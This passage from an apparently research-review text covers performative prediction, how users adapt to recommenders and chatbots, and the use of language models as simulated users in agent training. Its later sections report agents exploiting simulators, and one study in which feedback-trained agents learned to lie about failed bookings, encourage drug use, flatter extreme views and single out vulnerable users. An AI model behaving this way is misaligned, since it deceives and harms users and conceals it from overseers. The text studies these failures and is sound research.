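Recent theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, as people's music listening might. Under its definition, a sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. Like the original definition, this one covers how well the models fit people but not how the models have affected them.

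### When the policy changes the rules of preference change

A recommender takes a series of actions, so its policy can affect both the reward for an action and the state that follows. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this as a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy. A policy is stable if it is the best response to the environment it creates, and optimal if it earns the highest total reward after the environment has responded to it.

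They illustrate the difference with two actions, A and B. If a policy takes A with probability *p*, A earns 0.5 − *εp* and B earns 0.5 + *εp*. Whenever *p* is above zero, B earns more, so retraining leads to a stable policy that always takes B and earns 0.5 per step. But taking A a quarter of the time earns an average of 0.5 + *ε*/8 per step, because taking A increases the reward for B.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender followed a similar pattern when it gave up clicks early in a session to get more later. In Mandal and colleagues' example, repeated retraining never finds such a strategy because each round treats the current environment as fixed, but a method that searches for the optimal policy would find it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier methods as reaching only stable, suboptimal policies, and aims for optimal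 ones. That is an improvement if the reward correctly counts harm to users. If the reward is engagement, or includes a penalty from an outdated model, a method that optimizes it better may find more manipulation.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the designer adds a strong enough regularizer, a term that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. For an environment with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, their formula gives the regularizer a weight of about 2 million. This would overwhelm the reward, which can't total more than 10 if each step earns at most 1. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much weaker regularizer.

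*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the theory to environments that also depend on their previous state. Its method deploys the same policy several times before retraining, which gives the environment time to adjust.

### Evidence that real users adapt

The convergence theory has little support from live systems. Both Perdomo et al. and Brown et al. started from real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond. The evidence that users adapt is stronger.

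For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so people's actions couldn't affect what they heard during a session. Before the second session, Cen and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the second.

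Cen and colleagues also told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This group liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar tastes. A model that treats likes as a direct sign of taste would wrongly attribute the effect of participants' beliefs about the algorithm to their preferences.

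In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described similar behaviour on real platforms, such as not clicking "like" on a song they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar recommendations. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs. The experiment also gave people explicit information about the algorithm, which platforms rarely do, so it can't show how much users adapt in ordinary use.

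People also adapt to chatbots. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, each chatbot kept the same manner, but ratings of how engaging it was fell by 0.17 points per session for chatbots that sought a relationship and rose by 0.19 for those that avoided one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings commonly used to train AI systems overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. A preference-dynamics model fitted to the first few sessions could be out of date within the month.

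Across all the chatbots, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week. Most of this rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may not reflect steadily growing attachment.

Other studies suggest that people's responses depend on the product and on what researchers measure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group completed a survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had continued using the chatbot after the study, while 40 in the word-game group had continued playing. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment to the AI rose 33 percentage points more in one usage group than in the comparison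 group. A model that predicted that everyone becomes attached to chatbots, or that nobody does, would be wrong for many people.

Data from real platforms mostly concern immediate effects. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from second to first position raised clicks by 0.0048 per impression, or 21 percent. This shows that a platform can influence what users click, but not that it changes their tastes or that people adapt over time.

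### Deciding when to retrain

The right update schedule depends on why the model is out of date. If the world has changed, the designer should refit the model as soon as there are enough new data. If the mix of users has changed and the designer can identify the groups, reweighting the existing data to match the current mix may be enough. In the earlier video example, this would correct the predicted shift from 0.18 to 0.34 without waiting to see anyone's tastes change. If users are still adjusting to the system, early data will understate the full effect.

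To tell these causes apart, the designer has to compare people with and without the system's influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing whether predictions affect outcomes by randomly assigning one of two predictions to each case and comparing the results. For example, a video service could treat a random half of its new users as if the model had predicted that they like political clips, and compare the two groups' choices a month later. But the test raises the same ethical problem as random recommendations, and it can detect only effects that the platform records.

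Monitoring how accurately the model predicts users' next choices takes less work. A sudden drop in accuracy is a good sign that behaviour has changed, but it doesn't show whether preferences have. In Cen and colleagues' study, one sentence about the algorithm led participants to change their behaviour. If a platform mistook such a change for new tastes, it might penalize a harmless policy or reward a harmful one.

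Accuracy can also improve while preferences change. Suppose a model always predicts that users will choose politics over comedy. If they do so 60 percent of the time at launch and 90 percent after months of exposure, the model's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, and an alarm that responds only to falling accuracy never goes off. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual choices would expose the change if the model still gave politics a 60 percent chance, but regular refitting would keep the predictions close to the choices. As in tests on held-out data, good average accuracy can also hide large errors for a small group of users. No check based on choices can detect a change in preferences that leaves choices the same.

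A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping a copy of the launch model and never retraining it. In the example of users who respond gradually, the regularly retrained model is never wrong by more than 0.1 hours, but the launch model's error grows towards a full hour. That error measures how far behaviour has moved since launch. Comparing it with the launch model's error for held-out users on a safe policy helps show how much of the movement the system caused.

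## Language models as stand-ins for users

Training a conversational agent, such as a customer-service chatbot, by reinforcement learning can take tens of thousands of conversations. Few designers could find enough people for that, so they often use a language model to play the user, called a user simulator. One inexpensive model could play the user in 64,000 training conversations for about $1,100, based on costs given in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026).

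A user simulator is also a model of how people respond to the agent, even if its designer never fitted it to records of preference change. Its predictions come from the language model's training text and a prompt describing the user.

### How a simulated user works

The prompt normally gives the language model a goal and a persona. The prompt in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) instructs the model to act as a realistic user, never break character, and end the conversation once it has achieved its goal. After each message from the agent, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next reply. At the end, a fixed rule may score the agent, for example by checking whether it booked the right flight. In other systems, the same model or another one rates the agent, much as a customer would in a survey.

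An invented conversation shows where the simulator has to predict human behaviour. A video service is training an agent to handle cancellations.

1. The prompt tells the simulator to play Ann, a busy nurse who wants to cancel because she watches too much.
2. The simulator opens by asking to cancel, which follows directly from the prompt.
3. The agent replies that it will be sad to see Ann go, and mentions that her favourite series returns on Friday.
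4. The simulator writes that Ann will stay for another month. Nothing in the prompt describes how she reacts to such appeals, so this reply is the language model's own prediction of how influence affects her.
5. The simulator rates the conversation 5 out of 5, and the agent receives the rating as its reward.

An error at step 4 puts the simulated user in the wrong state for the rest of the conversation, and an error at step 5 directly makes the score wrong. Real subscribers like Ann might cancel anyway, or stay and resent it.

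Li and colleagues call this kind of prediction explicitly counterfactual, because it concerns what would happen if the agent took a particular action. A preference-dynamics model also makes counterfactual predictions. But a simulator that only writes replies does not estimate the user's preferences, so a designer who wanted to penalize preference change would have to infer it from those replies.

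### Simulated users with fixed goals

Most user simulators receive a goal that the agent isn't supposed to change. In *ARGUS* (2026), the simulated user's to-do list changes during the conversation, but the user's profile is static. *TurnFlow* (2026) lets the researcher decide in advance whether the user will accept or resist a suggestion at a given turn, which makes conversations with different agents comparable. In its tests, a simulator that improvised freely could drift away from the scenario. The simulated user in *BASIS* (2026) holds a hidden belief about what has gone wrong and is prompted not to change it immediately when attempted fixes fail.

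These choices are sensible for testing whether an agent can process a refund. But if a simulated user's preferences can't change, a penalty on preference change will be zero for every policy, including one that would turn real people into conspiracy theorists.

Ann's change of mind is the other common case. Her prompt neither rules out a change nor describes how one would happen, so whether she changes her mind depends on which responses the language model assigns high probability. Rewording the prompt or using a different model might keep her set on cancelling, and nobody has checked either outcome against real subscribers.

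Some recent simulators explicitly model how the user changes. The one in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) keeps a record of the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. It classifies each of the agent's messages as an attempt to influence, a request for information or a social remark. Only an attempt to influence can change the record. A language model proposes the change, and rules based on two psychological theories of persuasion constrain it.

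In this simulator, a social remark can change the user's mood but not their desires. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's relationship-seeking manner increased people's interest in AI companionship. The simulator would not reproduce this effect unless it classified the friendly messages as attempts to influence the user.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) instead puts the rule in the prompt, which instructs the model to change the simulated user's beliefs and values slowly and only with "genuine justification", while letting emotions and intentions respond to the current turn. That may be how people ought to change their values, but a model that followed this instruction perfectly would leave out the people manipulation works on, who change their values without good reason. In *KnowSim* (2026), rules from learning theory determine what the simulated user comes to understand. For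 example, a good explanation advances the user's knowledge by one step unless they lack the background for it. *KnowSim* models learning, so it doesn't predict what the user will want.

A simulated user designed to have a changing state may not change in practice. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had simulated users report four ratings of their experience as a conversation went on. All four ratings stayed at their first value in 8.2 to 82.0 percent of multi-turn conversations, depending on the language model. The ratings fell when the simulated user did something negative, such as clicking "dislike", but *UXBench Pro* cautions that agreement between a simulator's reported state and its own behaviour doesn't validate the state.

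### Three standards for a simulator

Researchers usually measure whether a simulator sounds human and follows its assigned role, but a penalty on preference change depends on whether the simulator responds to influence as people do.

Suppose 10 percent of real users adopt a political view after a neutral explanation, and 40 percent adopt it after a flattering one. One simulator reproduces both rates, while another adopts the view 10 percent of the time in either case. Both will match recorded conversations equally well if the recordings contain only neutral explanations. If the test also checks whether the simulated user sticks to the views in its prompt, the simulator that doesn't respond to flattery may even score higher.

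### Sounding and behaving like a person

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the most direct comparison of simulated users with people. They used τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with each of three separate groups covering every task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The main comparison used GPT-5.2 as the agent for both. Participants then rated the agent in a survey, and language models rated the same conversations.

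Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: style, the amount of information in each message, how users handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds on tasks of similar difficulty and how users rate the agent. People scored 92.7 when the human groups were compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

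The table shows some of the behavioural differences for GPT-4o, one of the better-known models in the comparison.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to be less accusatory than people. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people, but it had a higher success rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

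GPT-5.1's ratings also differed from people's. It overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18 percent of the rating scale and its human-likeness by 55 percent, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Replacing these ratings with τ-bench's fixed rule, which checks the final state of a database, wouldn't solve the problem. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33 percent of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful.

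Better prompting didn't help in a small follow-up. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviours became more like people's, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The behavioural scores are approximate because they rely on matching words and patterns. A more important limit is that the human participants were also playing a role. Someone who agrees to act as a customer booking a flight from New York to Seattle has no preference of their own for the agent to change. A perfect score on the index would therefore be weak evidence that a simulator changes its mind when a person would.

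People and simulators also differ in less scripted tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users. Both groups planned trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. People more often worked out a plan step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups talked to different mixes of AI assistants, which may explain part of the difference.

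*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users sound human. Six language models played the user in 795 recorded conversations, and one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, was also the main judge. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed the most human, but the scores depended heavily on the judge. On one measure of realism, the same GPT-4o simulator scored between about 0.45 and 0.81 depending on which model judged it.

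A simulated user can seem more human than the real one. On one dataset, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the user's side of conversations and also judged it against the real person's, preferring the simulated version 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When Hathidara and colleagues replaced the full description of the user's goal with a short topic phrase, the figure rose to 84 percent, but the simulated user became less like the particular person it was imitating. The judge may also have favoured its own style of writing, although in a separate check on other simulators, its scores agreed moderately well with human ones.

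Hathidara and colleagues made the assistant follow the course of the recorded conversation so that simulated and real users had the same context. This is a fair way to compare style, but it doesn't test how the simulator would respond to assistant behavior missing from the recording, which may include flattery.

### Following the assigned role

Jain and Sandhu tested whether seven language models follow their instructions when simulating users, using 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family with GPT-5.5 as the agent. One language model wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the simulator's private instructions, a second reviewed them, and the first graded the conversations. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every applicable criterion. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

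Changing only the simulated user raised the agent's average success rate from 64 to 80 percent. The simulator broke its instructions in 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded. Most often it gave information too early. In one phone-support task, the simulated customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although its instructions said to wait until the agent asked. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still received full reward.

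Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, so a designer who looked only at the reward would miss a difference in the agent's behavior. In successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent used software tools 1.06 fewer times on average, so it had less practice at finding things out.

The grading missed some failures. In some of the phone-support tasks, Jain and Sandhu could check directly whether the simulated user had made the required changes to the phone. They found 54 conversations in which the user had not made a required change, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

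They point out that their score measures whether a simulator follows its instructions, not whether it resembles people. The two can conflict when a user's preferences change, because a simulated user fails if it abandons its goal or settles for an insufficient outcome. If a skilled salesperson would talk most real customers out of a refund, a simulated customer who gave in would lose points for behaving realistically.

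### Responding to influence as people do

Comparing how people and simulators respond to influence requires giving both the same messages and recording how their views change. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this with 391 people in the UK in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Each person rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six language models simulated each person using their demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and initial rating.

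When given the real initial rating, five of the six models predicted final ratings that were not significantly too high or too low on average. Errors for individual people were larger, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less.

These differences matter for training. Suppose nine in ten real users ignore a message and the tenth shifts by two points, while every simulated user shifts by 0.2. The average shift is the same, but a penalty that only counts shifts above one point would be zero in the simulation.

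The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with those of the people they were simulating. People also disagreed with one another about the comments, so even a good simulator might not have scored highly. And a comment that someone finds convincing isn't necessarily the one that changes their view. Still, an agent has to choose between messages, and these results give little reason to trust a simulator's predictions of which would influence a particular person more.

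Some models also responded to changes in wording that didn't affect people. Half of the participants saw each statement reversed. On basic income, people's support fell by similar amounts with either wording (0.43 and 0.36 points). Support among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants fell by 0.54 points with one wording and 0.05 with the other. Training might therefore favour wording that appears to limit preference change but makes no difference to real people.

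Without the real initial ratings, none of the six models could infer people's starting views from demographics and personality, and their predictions of final views were systematically wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where each round starts from the simulated views of the previous one. Even if the first round uses real opinions, later rounds may gradually move away from the conditions under which the models performed reasonably well.

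*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked how people's agreement with a claim changed during a conversation. GPT-5 tried to persuade participants of the claim, and in most conditions participants reported their agreement after each of its messages. Their patterns of change formed two groups of similar size. Agreement barely moved in one group, while in the other it moved a lot early on and then partly returned to where it started.

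Moore and colleagues compared three simulators. Two were prompted language models, one of which also received a description of how the user's beliefs depend on one another. The third stored the user's beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network, updated them by a fixed rule after every message, and used a language model to turn the updated beliefs into a reply.

One test of the simulators used a persuader that gave no arguments and only declared the claim true or false at each turn. In both prompted models, these declarations moved the simulated user's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repeated declarations moved the belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 0.01. In the Bayesian network, the declarations moved beliefs less than GPT-5 did.

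The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. The persuader without arguments ranked first against five leading language models with one prompted simulator, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. An agent trained on the prompted simulators could therefore learn to repeat itself instead of giving reasons. Moore and colleagues warn against using an unfaithful simulator as a training objective.

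The evidence that the network resembles people is weaker. A language model rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the prompted models). But when Moore and colleagues compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs, the average errors were almost the same: 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both of the other simulators. They also assumed that bare declarations don't persuade people, but didn't test this, because their human participants faced only GPT-5 as a persuader. The assumption is reasonable, but repetition can influence people too. The network also leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity, and it models beliefs about a claim, not what someone wants.

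Evidence on average responses is more encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, describes a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the average effects on people. Language models clearly contain useful information about how people respond. But a survey experiment usually tests a short message written by a researcher, and predictions can correlate highly with results across many experiments while being far off for particular messages. An agent in training looks for messages that score unusually well over many turns, and those may be the ones a simulator gets wrong.

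### Training simulators to be more human

Most language models learn to be helpful assistants, which may explain why they make such polite and cooperative users. One remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. UserLM was trained this way on 384,000 conversations, according to Li and colleagues. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, though, its 8-billion-parameter version scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The other three specialized models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' weak results with the agent to difficulty following complex instructions. Hathidara and colleagues had better results with a different specialized model, which beat several much larger models on two measures of realism.

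Another approach rewards the simulator for passing as a particular person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a judge, itself a language model, some of a user's past messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score *s* from 1, if it is confident that the real reply is the human one, to 7, if it is confident that the simulated reply is. The simulator's reward is

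(min(*s*, 5) − 1)/6

The reward stops rising at a score of 5. In early experiments without this limit, the simulator learned to score higher than real people on the judge's measure of human-likeness, which Wang and colleagues regarded as a sign that the simulator was exploiting the judge.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In ordinary chat, people chose the simulated reply 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50 and 52 percent, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. At least in chat, then, the training made the simulator convincing to people as well as to the judge.

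A simulator can pass as someone without predicting what they will say. In one version of the chat test, the simulator's replies scored only 4.7 percent for similarity to what the user had written. A low score is understandable, because a person could reasonably give many different replies, but some of those would accept the assistant's suggestion and others would reject it. A judge could find both kinds equally human, so the reward does little to train the simulator to produce each at the right frequency.

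Wang and colleagues warn that if the judge has systematic blind spots, the simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more humanlike. An agent trained with such a simulator would depend on two learned models, the simulator and the judge, but the agent's designer would see only the simulator's replies. The human test gives some protection, but it covered single replies, not how views change over a conversation.

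A simulator could learn how people respond to influence more directly from experiments that randomly vary an agent's behaviour and measure people's preferences before and after, as Kirk and colleagues did. Ordinary chat records contain users' replies only to what the assistant happened to say, so training on them has the same coverage problems as training a preference-dynamics model on a platform's log.

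## Agents that learn to exploit simulated users

An agent that trains with a simulated user tries many thousands of messages, and training reinforces the kinds that work. Some may work only on the simulator. Suppose the simulated Ann always agrees to stay another month when the cancellation agent writes that it will be sad to see her go. Training will favour that message even if most real subscribers would ignore it and cancel. An agent exploits a simulator when training selects behaviour that scores well because the simulated user wrongly responds to it or rewards it.

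### How to detect exploitation

Researchers can save copies of the agent throughout training and test each copy with the training simulator and with either people or a different simulator. If scores rise with the training simulator but fall with the other users, the agent may be exploiting the training simulator's errors. Spoken-dialogue researchers, including Schatzmann and colleagues, were already testing policies across simulators in the 2000s.

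Suppose three successive checkpoints of an agent succeed in 50, 70 and 85 percent of tasks with the simulated user they were trained on, and in 40, 55 and 35 percent with a second simulated user. The initial 10-point gap shows only that the second user is harder to serve. That difficulty can't explain the later fall from 55 to 35 percent, because the second user hasn't changed.

The fall could also come from a lost skill. If the training simulator never changes the subject, for example, the agent may forget how to handle people who do. This isn't exploitation, because forgetting doesn't raise the agent's score with the training simulator. The test can also miss exploitation when both simulators share an error. For example, an agent that relies on simulated users being polite could do well with both simulators and still fail with real people.

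Testing an agent at only one point in training can mislead too. In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter model simulating the user, then swapped the simulators. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

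### A predictable simulator

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *LOGIGEN*. Their agents handle requests that require changes to a company's database, such as booking a business trip within the company's spending rules. A program calculates the reward by comparing the final database with the correct version. An agent could therefore benefit from a simulated user's replies, but not from impressing a grader.

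They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user, at two settings of the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1.0, it picks the more likely word about 98 percent of the time at 0.1. A simulator at 0.1 therefore gives almost the same reply whenever it receives the same message, so a phrasing that gets a helpful hint once will nearly always get it again.

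Zeng and colleagues then tested the agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1 as the user. They published the results as curves, without exact scores.

| Temperature of the training simulator | Reward during training | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | Stayed high | On retail tasks, peaked at about step 600 to 700, then fell sharply |
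| 1.0 | Lower | No decline | Stable or improving, and eventually higher than the other agent |

With the predictable simulator, further training made the agent worse at completing retail tasks when GPT-4.1 simulated the user, while its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not decline. Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. This is plausible, but they give no example conversations to support it. An agent that had lost practice with other kinds of user could produce the same results. The comparison between temperatures doesn't show which explanation is right, since a predictable user makes both more likely.

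The result also matters for how researchers report success. The paper's headline success rate of 79.5 percent on a standard benchmark comes from an agent trained and tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. It is reassuring that this training used a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which performance held up when GPT-4.1 played the user in the smaller experiment. But GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, and neither agent dealt with real customers.

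### Training on simulated approval

If the simulated user also supplies the reward, an agent can get that reward by winning approval instead of doing the task well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even for 2024. Carroll and Dragan, who both worked on the study, had proposed the penalty on preference change in 2022.

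In each round, the agent talked to simulated users, who gave its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made approved messages more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated agent started the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually also supplied the ratings, but GPT-4o-mini supplied them in one setting where the smaller model wasn't realistic enough. Each conversation had at most two exchanges.

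| Setting | What earned approval | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful act the user is considering | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
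| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

In the booking setting, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. Besides lying, the agent sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

The agent started as a safety-trained model that mostly behaved well, and it found higher-reward behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. When Williams and colleagues let the trained models write private reasoning before they replied, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. A designer who looked for a stated plan to manipulate users could therefore miss the harmful behaviour.

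In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users approved of harmful encouragement. The agent learned to give it to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. The agent could easily identify them in the simulation because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a long conversation history might contain similar clues.

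Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety-training examples into the training data, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the agent's results on safety tests. They also had language models filter out problematic conversations before each round of training. This worked somewhat better but sometimes led the agent to manipulate users more subtly, likely because manipulation the filter missed stayed in the data and still earned approval. The manipulative agents often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

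Whether these agents exploited an error depends on how real people would respond. If 2 percent of real users would approve of being encouraged to take drugs, the simulator modeled them accurately and the value gap would be zero. The agent would still harm those users, because the reward itself was wrong. If no real users would approve, the agents exploited an error in the simulator. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, but they find it plausible for a minority of users.

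### Simulators trained on people's messages

One way to reduce exploitation is to make the simulator more varied. Raising the temperature is a simple way to do this, and Zeng and colleagues also suggest using several different models, a range of personas and users who interrupt. But a varied simulator isn't necessarily realistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared variety with training on human data and tested the resulting assistants on people.

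One study used four user simulators built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was prompted to play a user with a given goal. The second played the same role but opened with a real person's first message, and the third had personas, such as an impatient user, added to its prompt. The fourth was fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models. The study then trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, using the same training method and the same two language models as judges.

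The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100 and the results with people, who compared only two of the trained assistants with the untrained one.

| Simulator used in training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | People's choices won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
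| Role-playing, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Role-playing with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person compared replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. Training with the role-playing simulator had raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and 12 with the fine-tuned one, but it produced no detectable improvement for people. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3 percent of the time.

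The role-play training neither helped people nor made the assistant worse for them, so the result is a weaker sign of exploitation than the fall in the *LOGIGEN* experiment. Part of the 20-point gain may also have come from exploiting the judges, for example by writing in a style they overrate. But the difference between the two trained assistants can't be due to the judges, because both assistants trained with the same ones.

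Giving the simulator varied personas improved the assistant trained with it, but fine-tuning the simulator on people's messages helped more. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 55.4 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The figure rose to 61.3 percent with personas and 68.4 percent with fine-tuning. Using a larger and newer role-playing model gave no significant further gain, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did, and a 32-billion-parameter version raised the figure to 75.0 percent. More capable models apparently don't become better substitutes for people unless they also learn from people's behaviour.

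Suh and colleagues caution that the simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. The people in WildChat were replying to older OpenAI models, so their messages contain no reactions to an assistant with newly learned habits. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones, retraining the simulator repeatedly, or using a simulator that estimates its own uncertainty, much as the robotics methods do.

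### Calibrating a simulator to another simulator

A simulated user can be easy to exploit if its designer gives it the answer. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter agents to edit documents and to help with hard mathematics problems. The simulated user's prompt included the finished document or the correct solution so that it could judge the agent's work. According to Wang and colleagues, simulators that rely on prompts alone tend to accept wrong answers or reveal the right ones too early. An agent trained with such a simulator could learn to get the answer from it instead of working it out.

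The study compared an agent trained with a prompted simulator to one trained with a "calibrated" simulator, which was first fine-tuned on recorded conversations. A third agent trained on fixed records, without a live simulator. The editing score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the agent's document matches the target.

| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
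| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed records | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator left the agent six points worse at editing than no training. Exploitation would produce such a drop, which is large compared with the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 1 to 2 points). The same training improved mathematics accuracy by seven points, so an unrealistic simulated user doesn't harm performance on every task.

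The evidence for calibration is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe the method as matching the simulator to human behaviour, but no people took part. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in both the recorded conversations and the final test, and also judged the mathematics answers. The calibrated simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, which may explain much of its advantage over the prompted simulator. On editing, it beat the fixed records by less than a point, well within the variation between runs.

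Wang and colleagues also prove a bound, similar to the simulation lemma, on the gap between an agent's scores with a simulator and with real users. The bound depends on the simulator's average error at each turn of the conversations the tested agent would have with real users. The simulator was calibrated on conversations with the untrained agent, so a close fit to those conversations doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate for the trained agent.

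### Simulators built to be difficult

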